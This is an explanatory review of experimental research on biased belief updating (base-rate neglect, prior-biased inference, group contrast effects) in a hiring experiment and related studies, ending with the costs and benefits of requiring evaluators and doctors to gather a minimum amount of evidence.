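In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) found a similar bias in a more abstract task. Participants judged members of two groups, green and orange, from a visual signal that was hard to read. They interpreted the same signal as more favorable when it came from a member of the stronger group. The researchers call this *representative signal distortion*, because people see new evidence about a person as more typical of that person's group than it really is. The distortion disappeared when participants could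 not contrast the two groups.

Evaluators in the hiring experiment are very unlikely to have misperceived the signals, because a green plus leaves much less room for interpretation than a blurry picture. They may still have misjudged what the signals meant. But if they had read every signal about the stronger group too favorably, the effect should also have appeared after positive signals. A negative signal takes a candidate from 60% to 33%, and a positive signal takes the same candidate to 82%. A distortion of the odds that adds 1.9 points at 33% would add about 1.2 points at 82%. The estimated effect after a positive signal was close to zero, with a margin of error of about one point either way. Evaluators seem to have used the comparison mainly as a reason to doubt signals that went against what they expected.

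Coffman and colleagues review studies outside the laboratory that describe similar behavior. Sarsons (2017) found that after a patient had a bad outcome, referrals to female surgeons fell more than referrals to male surgeons. Egan and colleagues (2022) found that female financial advisers faced heavier punishment for misconduct than male advisers. Employers and referring doctors don't know exactly how informative a bad outcome is, so it is harder to distinguish a biased reading of the evidence from mistaken beliefs in these studies than in an experiment.

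In what Benjamin calls *prior-biased inference*, people give more weight to a signal that agrees with their current belief than to one that contradicts it. The best-known evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting it deters crime and one suggesting it doesn't. After reading a short summary of a study, both sides said they had moved toward its conclusion. After reading the details, along with criticisms and replies, those who disagreed with the conclusion went back to their original view. By the end, both sides said their opinions had become more extreme, in opposite directions.

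People whose opinions move further apart after seeing the same evidence are not necessarily irrational. Someone who opposes capital punishment may also have learned over the years to distrust studies with a certain political slant, and so have grounds to discount a study in its favor. Benjamin cites a proof by Benoît and Dubra (2018) that Bayesians with such background beliefs can diverge in this way. Critics have also pointed out that opinions tend to diverge when researchers ask people how much their views have changed, but not when researchers compare their views before and after.

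Experiments with colored balls and known probabilities exclude such background beliefs, and their results are mixed. Benjamin lists three such experiments in economics that tested for prior-biased inference after a series of signals. Charness and Dave (2017) found it, Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues did not, and none of the three found the opposite.

### Base-rate neglect

The same person can show both base-rate neglect and prior-biased inference, because the first affects how much weight they give their earlier belief and the second affects how they weigh new evidence. Charness and Dave's participants gave their earlier belief too little weight and also responded more to signals that agreed with it.

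Kahneman and Tversky (1973) drew wide attention to base-rate neglect with a description of a man named Jack, who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They asked how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants heard that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. However much Jack's hobbies should count, they should count equally in both groups, so under Bayes' rule the odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.4. The average answers were 55% and 50%, and the odds they imply differ by a factor of only 1.2.

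Kahneman and Tversky's participants understood the base rates, since they reported the correct share when given no description. But when they read a description of a man named Dick, written to fit engineers and lawyers equally well, the median participant in both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. Later experiments only sometimes found that people neglected base rates after reading uninformative descriptions.

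Like the description of Dick, the candidate profiles in the hiring experiment were nearly uninformative, since a preference for tigers or the beach barely helps predict test scores. Seeing these profiles may be one reason evaluators departed from the stated share before they had seen any signals. The evidence is only suggestive, because no evaluator made an assessment without a profile.

The neglect can occur even when people receive no new information. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) drew beads from one of two boxes, and after two draws participants were on average 69.9% sure which box it was. When the experimenter then drew a sample containing no beads and asked them to update, their average answer fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, the average answer stayed at 50%, so they knew the sample meant nothing. Asking people to revise a belief seems to be enough to weaken it.

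#### How much weight people give the prior

Benjamin's pooled estimates use d for the weight people put on the prior, which is 1 under Bayes' rule. In experiments where people saw all the signals at once, d averaged 0.60, or 0.43 in the subset that paid for accuracy. In eight papers where people updated after every signal, the estimates ranged from 0.51 to 1.88, with a weighted average of 0.88. The table shows how a person using each weight would treat a 60% prior.

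| Weight on the prior | Treats a 60% prior as if it were |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 60% |
| 0.88 | 59% |
| 0.60 | 56% |
| 0.43 | 54% |

Base-rate neglect is mild when people update one signal at a time, but it builds up because each update discounts the earlier signals again. This stops people from ever becoming certain. With a d of 0.5 and signals as strong as those in the hiring experiment, someone who reads each new signal correctly would never become more than 90% sure, no matter how many positive signals they saw in a row. The same neglect also makes people jump to conclusions when one signal contradicts a strong prior.

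The sequential estimates use people's reported beliefs as the prior for the next update, and Benjamin notes that errors in those reports can distort the estimates. Two of the papers corrected for this and found similar weights.

If d is low enough, evidence for a claim can make people less sure of it. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky (1992), participants knew that one claim was 90% likely and then saw ten signals, each right 60% of the time. When six signals supported the claim and four opposed it, the correct answer was 95%, but the median answer was 70%. In the hiring experiment, an evaluator who correctly reached 93% after two positives would become less sure after a third only if d were below about 0.58.

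#### Why people neglect it

One explanation is that a vivid description attracts more attention than a dull statistic. Maya Bar-Hillel argued instead that people rank information by how relevant it seems and neglect whatever seems less relevant. She tested this in 1980 with a problem that contains only statistics. In a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The chance that the cab was green is 41%, but only about a tenth of her participants gave an answer close to that, and 36% said 80%.

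People use the base rate much more when they can see what it has to do with the case. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) changed the cab problem to say that blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents, which suggests that their drivers are careless, and far fewer people ignored the base rate. Bar-Hillel got a similar result by making the witness's evidence less specific. In her version, the witness remembered hearing an intercom, which was more common in green cabs, but did not see the cab.

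#### Learning from 200 rounds of feedback

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether experience teaches people to use the prior properly. They used the numbers from the cab problem (a 15% prior and a signal that is right 80% of the time). In each of 200 rounds, participants reported how likely the claim was to be true after each possible signal, then learned whether it was true. A record of all past results was on the screen.

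In the first round, more than half of participants gave answers that ignored the prior completely, and the average belief after a positive signal was 64%. By the last round, that average had fallen only to 54%, still above 50% when the correct belief was 41%.

Another group did not know the prior or the signal's accuracy, so they could learn only from results. After 200 rounds their average was 46%. Knowing these figures made people's final answers worse, because many used them to calculate a wrong answer and then trusted it. The difference between the two groups disappeared when the researchers left out participants who had ignored the prior in the first round.

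Three further versions of the experiment examined why people failed to learn.

| Version | Average belief after a positive signal, final round |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% |
| Told the prior and accuracy | 54% |
| Not told them | 46% |
| Told them, and told after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Told them, with past results summarized | 44% |
| Not told them, with past results summarized | 41% |

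A single message that the first answer was wrong almost eliminated the error, so these people could learn once they had a reason to doubt themselves. In another version, participants could lock in an answer and stop watching the results. Only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who did not know them.

Participants who had known the figures learned something they could apply to other problems. When everyone then received a new problem with a different prior and accuracy, this group came closer to the correct answer than those who had learned from results alone. Both groups still showed some neglect.

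Evaluators in the hiring experiment saw only five candidates and got no feedback, so they had no chance to discover that their starting beliefs were wrong. Those who relied most on group comparisons also tended to buy no signals. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel's results suggest this may be because people who are confident in a wrong answer see little point in looking further, but Coffman and colleagues did not measure confidence.

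### Neglecting priors while leaning on groups

In the hiring experiment, evaluators seemed to give group figures too much attention, although people who neglect priors should give them too little. Both findings can hold because each candidate came with two group figures, the share for their own group and the share for the other group.

In their initial assessments, evaluators gave too little weight to the share of the candidate's own group and too much to the other group's share, which was irrelevant. Relative advantage is the first share minus the second, so the estimates can be rewritten with a separate weight for each. Each additional point in the own group's share raised the initial assessment by about 0.61 points, when it should have raised it by 1. Each additional point in the other group's share lowered the assessment by 0.16 points, when it should have had no effect.

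The comparison brought the average difference between the groups' starting ratings closer to the correct one, without exaggerating it. Evaluators should have rated a 60% candidate 20 points above a 40% candidate. They rated them only about 9 points apart in equal pools and about 15 points apart in unequal pools. The comparison also brought the average rating of 40% candidates, which was too high, closer to 40%.

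Comparing the two groups is still a mistake, but a reform that prevented it might expose the other error. If evaluators saw only the share for the candidate's own group, they might still treat a 60% group and a 40% group as more alike than they are. Bar-Hillel's idea of relevance could explain both errors, since a difference between two groups makes group membership seem relevant to the task, while a single percentage does not. Nobody has tested this explanation in the hiring experiment.

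### When weak updating widens the gap

Under-inference, or reacting too little to information about individuals, can disadvantage a weaker group even if evaluators apply the same rule to everyone. Coffman and colleagues report that Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2023) found this in both abstract and gender-based experiments, where employers who under-inferred discriminated more against the disadvantaged group than a Bayesian would have.

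The odds formula shows how the starting belief affects later updates. The table gives an evaluator's belief about two candidates who each have one positive signal, for different weights on the signal (c) and the prior (d).

| Weights | 60% candidate | 40% candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (c = 1, d = 1) | 82% | 67% | 15 points |
| Signal underweighted (c = 0.5, d = 1) | 72% | 54% | 19 points |
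| Prior underweighted (c = 1, d = 0.5) | 79% | 71% | 8 points |
| Both underweighted (c = 0.5, d = 0.5) | 68% | 59% | 9 points |

An employer who underweights the signal rates the two candidates further apart, because the rating depends less on their own records and more on their groups. If the employer interviews anyone rated above 60%, both candidates should get an interview, but only the first does. Underweighting the prior brings the two ratings closer together.

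Biased updating can therefore help or harm the weaker group, depending on whether the weight on the signal or the weight on the prior is further below 1. With Benjamin's average weights for sequential tasks, 0.53 on the signal and 0.88 on the prior, the gap would widen slightly after one positive signal, to about 16 points. Those averages come from different tasks with wide variation between them, so they do not show how real employers behave.

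### Judging two people at once

Coffman and colleagues' evaluators saw one candidate at a time, and the other group appeared only as a percentage in a table. Real evaluators often consider two people at once. Sarnoff (2024), in *Dynamic updating about menus*, set up such a comparison and found that it made people from different groups seem more alike.

Sarnoff hired 160 workers on Prolific to answer questions from a test that the US military uses to assess recruits. Sarnoff formed two groups based on scores on a ten-question math quiz, one of workers who had scored 3, 5 or 7 and one of workers who had scored 4, 6 or 8. Another 180 people acted as employers, who knew how common each score was in a worker's group. In each of three rounds, they learned whether the worker had answered a randomly chosen quiz question correctly, then reported how likely they thought each possible score was.

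A third of the employers judged one worker at a time. Another third judged two workers from the same group side by side, and the rest judged one worker from each group. Sarnoff analyzed 150 of the 180 employers, leaving out those who made mistakes in more than half of the rounds.

Sarnoff tested the effect of pairing a worker with someone from a different group by comparing real mixed pairs with simulated ones, which were built from the answers of employers who had judged workers from a single group. Employers' final beliefs about the two workers were closer together in the real mixed pairs. If contrast had worked as it did in the hiring experiment, those beliefs should have been further apart.

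Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. First, Sarnoff's employers received evidence about both workers in the same round and answered for both on a split screen, so their answer for one may have pulled the other toward it. The hiring evaluators had no second answer to influence them. Second, Sarnoff's employers judged exact scores, while the hiring evaluators judged whether a candidate passed a bar that 60% of one group and 40% of the other had reached.

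Judging two people at once also seems to make people give less weight to what they already believed. In Sarnoff's study, employers who judged one worker at a time gave their earlier belief a weight of 0.79 to 0.87, depending on which scores the regression compared. Those who judged two workers from the same group gave it a weight of 0.69 to 0.74. One of the three drops was small enough to be chance, and Sarnoff warns that this kind of regression can mislead when people differ in how they update.

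The experiment had only about 50 employers in each arrangement, too few to establish whether side-by-side evaluation generally reduces group contrasts. A direct test would use both forms of the hiring task, with the same candidates and signals, and show the second candidate to only half of the evaluators.

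## What changes when evaluators must see all the evidence

Evaluators in the required-evidence treatment, who had to view all five signals, gave the right verdict on 84% of candidates, compared with 76% for evaluators who could choose how many signals to buy. Coffman and colleagues preregistered this comparison. They assigned people to the treatments at random, so the difference in treatment explains the 8-percentage-point gap.

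A Bayesian would be right 89.6% of the time, and so would anyone who counted the five signals and went with the majority. The evaluators who chose their evidence fell almost 14 points short. A simple split, calculated here from the published accuracy rates, attributes 8 of those points to letting people choose and the other 5 to 6 to errors that remain when people see all the evidence. This assumes that the evaluators who chose would have made the same errors as the others if they had seen all five signals, which is reasonable because the groups were randomly assigned.

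The split between missing and misused evidence looks different when calculated from the signals people actually bought. With perfect use of those signals, evaluators would have been right about 77% of the time, or slightly more because they were a little more likely to stop when the signals agreed. They were actually right 76% of the time, so nearly all of the shortfall in the chosen-evidence treatment came from missing evidence rather than misuse of the evidence people had. Requiring all five signals raised the best possible accuracy by about 12 points, and actual accuracy rose by 8.

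Evaluators were right only 84% of the time with five signals, so they must have gone against the majority for roughly 7% to 11% of candidates. The figure is about 7% if they did so equally often whatever the signals showed, and about 11% if they did so only when the signals split three to two. In the second case, they overruled the majority in about a third of those splits.

### Who bears the errors

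Evaluators were wrong more often about atypical candidates, meaning qualified candidates from a group where 40% were qualified and unqualified candidates from a group where 60% were. Across both treatments, they classified 76% of atypical candidates correctly, compared with 83% of typical ones. A Bayesian in this task would show no such gap, because the majority of five signals is equally reliable for both.

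Evaluators misjudged atypical candidates even more often when the two groups in the pool differed. This raised the error rate for atypical candidates by about 7 percentage points when evaluators chose the evidence and by about 3 points when they had to see all of it. The table shows how often evaluators judged atypical candidates correctly.

| Candidate | Chosen evidence, unequal groups | Chosen evidence, equal groups | Required evidence, unequal groups | Required evidence, equal groups |
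|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, from a 60% group | 61% | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| Qualified, from a 40% group | 69% | 74% | 81% | 84% |

Coffman and colleagues report that accuracy was 25 points higher in the best condition than in the worst for unqualified candidates, and 16 points higher for qualified ones (the rounded figures in the table give slightly less). Most of the improvement came from requiring evaluators to see all the evidence. Even with unequal groups, this requirement alone raised accuracy by 20 points for unqualified candidates and 12 for qualified ones.

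Overall accuracy was about the same in equal and unequal pools, so group differences mainly moved errors from typical candidates to atypical ones. An organization that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice this shift. Typical candidates make up 60% of every pool, so if unequal groups lowered accuracy for atypical candidates by 7 points in the chosen-evidence treatment, they must have raised it for typical candidates by nearly 5.

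Evaluators who chose their evidence also applied different standards of proof. When the other group was weaker, they needed fewer signals on average to pass a 60% candidate and more to reject one. When the other group was stronger, they needed more signals to pass a 40% candidate and fewer to reject one.

### The other group's effect on the verdict

In the chosen-evidence treatment, evaluators passed the 60% candidates 61% of the time when the groups were equal and 67% of the time when the other group was weaker. They passed the 40% candidates 46% of the time when the groups were equal and 40% of the time when the other group was stronger. A Bayesian would pass 58% of the stronger candidates and 42% of the weaker ones in either kind of pool, a gap of 16 points. The evaluators' gap was close to this in equal pools, at 15 points, but much too wide in unequal pools, at 27.

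Coffman and colleagues estimate that a 20-point relative advantage raised the chance of passing by about 5 percentage points when evaluators chose the evidence. About 4 of those points came from the quarter of cases in which evaluators bought no signals, where the advantage raised the chance of passing by 16 points. When evaluators had to see all five signals, the estimated effect was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

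The two treatments differ less clearly in what evaluators believed. The same advantage raised their final slider answer by about 2 points with chosen evidence and 1 point with required evidence, and this gap between the treatments could be due to chance. Biased updating persisted in the required-evidence treatment. But a bias of a few points changes a verdict only when the evaluator's belief is close to 50%, and after five signals it usually isn't.

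Requiring evaluators to see all the evidence removed the bias on average, but the bias still affected verdicts when the signals contradicted the prior. The estimates imply that a 60% candidate with three negative signals out of five was about 3 points more likely to pass when the other group was weaker. With five negative signals the difference was about 5 points, and with five positive signals there was no difference.

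Verdicts can also influence the next round of hiring. Coffman and colleagues describe an employer who correctly believes that 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified, and whose evaluators pass about 65% of the men and 40% of the women. They speculate that if performance on the job is hard to observe, the employer may mistake those pass rates for the share of each group that is qualified, and the perceived gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 25. If the evaluators had followed Bayes' rule, the same mistake would shrink the gap to 16 points, so the growth depends on the evaluators' errors.

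### People responded more to signals they had bought

In the hiring study, evaluators who had to view the signals moved their beliefs less than those who had bought them. The economists report this result in an appendix but do not discuss it in the main text. The table shows how many points higher or lower the evaluators' beliefs were after the same signals, holding the initial assessment constant.

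| Signals seen | 40% candidate | 60% candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| One negative | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Two positives | −6.5 | −6.3 |
| One positive, one negative | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Two negatives | +5.2 | +6.9 |

Every difference is statistically significant except those for mixed signals, where the two signals cancel and a weak response looks the same as a strong one. Either buying a signal makes people take it more seriously, or the people who buy signals would have taken them seriously anyway. The design can't separate these explanations because it did not determine which evaluators wanted a signal.

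#### Attentive people may choose more evidence

Evaluators in the chosen-evidence treatment bought at least two signals in 5,045 of 7,970 cases (63%). The required-evidence treatment also includes people who would have stopped sooner. If these people accounted for the whole difference in updating between the treatments, they would have to raise their beliefs about 17 points less than everyone else after two positive signals about a candidate with a 60% prior, and about 11 points less after one. A Bayesian's belief would rise by 33 and 22 points, so each gap is about half the Bayesian change. Such a difference between people would be large but not implausible.

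Ambuehl and Li found that people differ consistently in how strongly they respond to signals, and that these differences help predict their choices. These findings also support this explanation.

#### Paying for evidence may make people heed it

Other experiments suggest that how people get information affects how they use it. Robalo and Sayag (2013), in *Paying is Believing*, separated paying for information from choosing to get it in a laboratory experiment with 166 students in Amsterdam. The students had to judge whether the true state was Left or Right, and Right was 60% likely. They could see one ball drawn from an urn of five balls, three of which were black if the state was Right and one if it was Left. They then picked a number from 0 to 100. The best choice was 80 for someone sure of Right, 20 for someone sure of Left, and in between for someone unsure.

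Some students saw the ball for free, and others could pay to see it. A third group had to pay but could still decline to look.

| | Average answer after a black ball | Average answer after a white ball |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 74 | 44 |
| Free | 66.8 | 41.8 |
| Bought | 71.2 | 38.0 |
| Compulsory payment | 71.4 | 35.3 |

Students who paid moved their answers further in both directions, and it made no significant difference whether they had chosen to pay. Those who got the ball for free and those who had to pay looked at it about equally often (79% and 74% of the time), so a difference in who looked is unlikely to explain the result. Robalo and Sayag attribute it to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people make more use of something because they have already paid for it. Paying brought students' answers closer to the best one after a black ball but took them further from it after a white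 one.

Sunk costs seem unlikely to explain the 6-point difference in the hiring experiment. They could have had some effect, because evaluators paid for signals only in the chosen-evidence treatment. But a signal cost 5 cents, about 5% of the value of a first signal, whereas the price in Amsterdam was about 60% of what the information was worth.

Finding information oneself may matter even when the information is free. *Not Learning from Others*, by Conlon, Mani and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people responded much less to information that someone else had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This was true even when they watched the other person's information appear. The parallel with the hiring evaluators is loose, because both groups got their signals from the same computer. It is closer for a manager who receives references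 that the personnel department collected.

Choice does not always change how people read evidence. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020), in *Protecting the Ego*, gave people feedback on whether they had scored in the top half of an IQ test. Some chose the form of the feedback, and others had it assigned. Both groups discounted bad news when it came as a plain grey signal without a description.

The required-evidence treatment may also have given people less reason to think about each signal. Someone who knows that three more are coming can put off forming a careful opinion, while someone deciding whether to stop needs one now. A follow-up experiment could ask all evaluators whether they want the next signal, then show it to a random half regardless of their answers. If, among those shown the signal, people who had declined it responded less than people who had asked for it, the gap would show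 how much of the difference comes from who chooses to see evidence.

### What a minimum-evidence rule would gain and cost

Coffman and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to gather a certain amount of information about every candidate, and call for research on how this would work outside the laboratory. Another proposed remedy for discrimination based on mistaken beliefs is to make information available. This was not enough in their experiment, because many evaluators did not look at cheap and accurate signals.

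A rule could require evaluators to see fewer than all five signals. The table shows estimates of what different minimums could achieve in the hiring task, based on how many signals evaluators bought. The estimates assume that people use whatever they see perfectly, and that those who bought more than the minimum would still do so.

| Minimum number of signals | Highest accuracy possible | Extra signals per candidate |
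|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0 |
| One | 81% | 0.2 |
| Two | 83% | 0.6 |
| Three | 86% | 1.2 |
| Four | 87% | 1.9 |
| Five | 90% | 2.7 |

A minimum of one signal gives the most improvement for the effort, because it affects only the cases in which evaluators would otherwise judge the candidate on the profile alone, which are also the cases in which group comparisons distorted verdicts most. The real gains would probably be smaller than those in the table, since people who must look at evidence seem to respond to it less. Evaluators could also come to see the minimum as the proper amount and stop there, which would reduce the gains further. But Aycinena and colleagues show that a promise of free information can instead give people a reason to gather more of their own.

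Whether a minimum amount of evidence is worth requiring depends on the price of evidence. In the hiring task, viewing all five signals raised accuracy by 8 points, which was worth 52 cents on a verdict that counted. It took 2.7 more signals per candidate than evaluators chose to buy. If they would have bought the same number at any price, the benefit of the requirement exceeds its cost when a signal costs less than about 19 cents.

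The same requirement would lose money in Descamps, Massoni and Page's urn task if each ball cost one Australian dollar. Buying five balls instead of one, the optimal number, would raise accuracy from 60% to 68%. That gain is worth about $1.65 when the prize is $20, but the four extra balls would cost $4. People who had to fix their viewing time in advance tended to watch for too long, so whoever sets a minimum may also set it too high.

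A rule can avoid some of this waste by letting evaluators stop once the remaining evidence could not change the verdict, as the Bayesian does in the hiring task. The rule works in that task because the signals are equally strong and the limit is fixed, but a manager can't say in advance how many good references would outweigh a bad one.

### Required evidence in medicine

Requiring doctors to gather a minimum amount of evidence could delay diagnosis, and some tests can harm the patient. The requirement would also have to specify which evidence to gather. *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making* (Gruppen, Wolf and Billi, 1991) compared physicians who had to gather a limited amount of information with physicians who received all of it. The physicians often failed to pick out the most useful information in both conditions, but their diagnoses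 largely agreed with those that formal methods gave for the same data.

That resembles the result in the chosen-evidence treatment, where evaluators lost more from the evidence they hadn't seen than from how they used the evidence they had. But every signal in the hiring experiment was equally useful, so evaluators only had to decide how many to view. A doctor, by contrast, can order many tests and still learn little. Gruppen and colleagues found that some decisions were based on information with no diagnostic value, and a rule about how much information to gather would not prevent that.

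When doctors misdiagnose a case after viewing only some of the evidence, the missing evidence is not always the reason. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians diagnosed simulated cases and chose which test results to view. They viewed 48% of the results on average and made the wrong diagnosis 47% of the time. They viewed slightly more in the case they most often got wrong, a rare form of Cushing's syndrome (52% viewed, 73% wrong), than in a case of Addison's disease (44% viewed, 33% wrong). Stopping too early was the main cause of error in only one of the five cases. The study didn't require anyone to view every result, so it can't show how many errors such a requirement would have prevented.

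When more evidence takes a lot of time or money to gather, adding a second judge may be a better use of resources. *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process* (Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 88 medical students diagnosed simulated emergency patients, either alone or in pairs, using up to 30 pieces of information. The pairs were substantially more accurate, although they did not gather information differently. In the 2023 experiment, 109 students received the test results and had only to interpret them or combine them into a diagnosis. Pairs did slightly better at both tasks.
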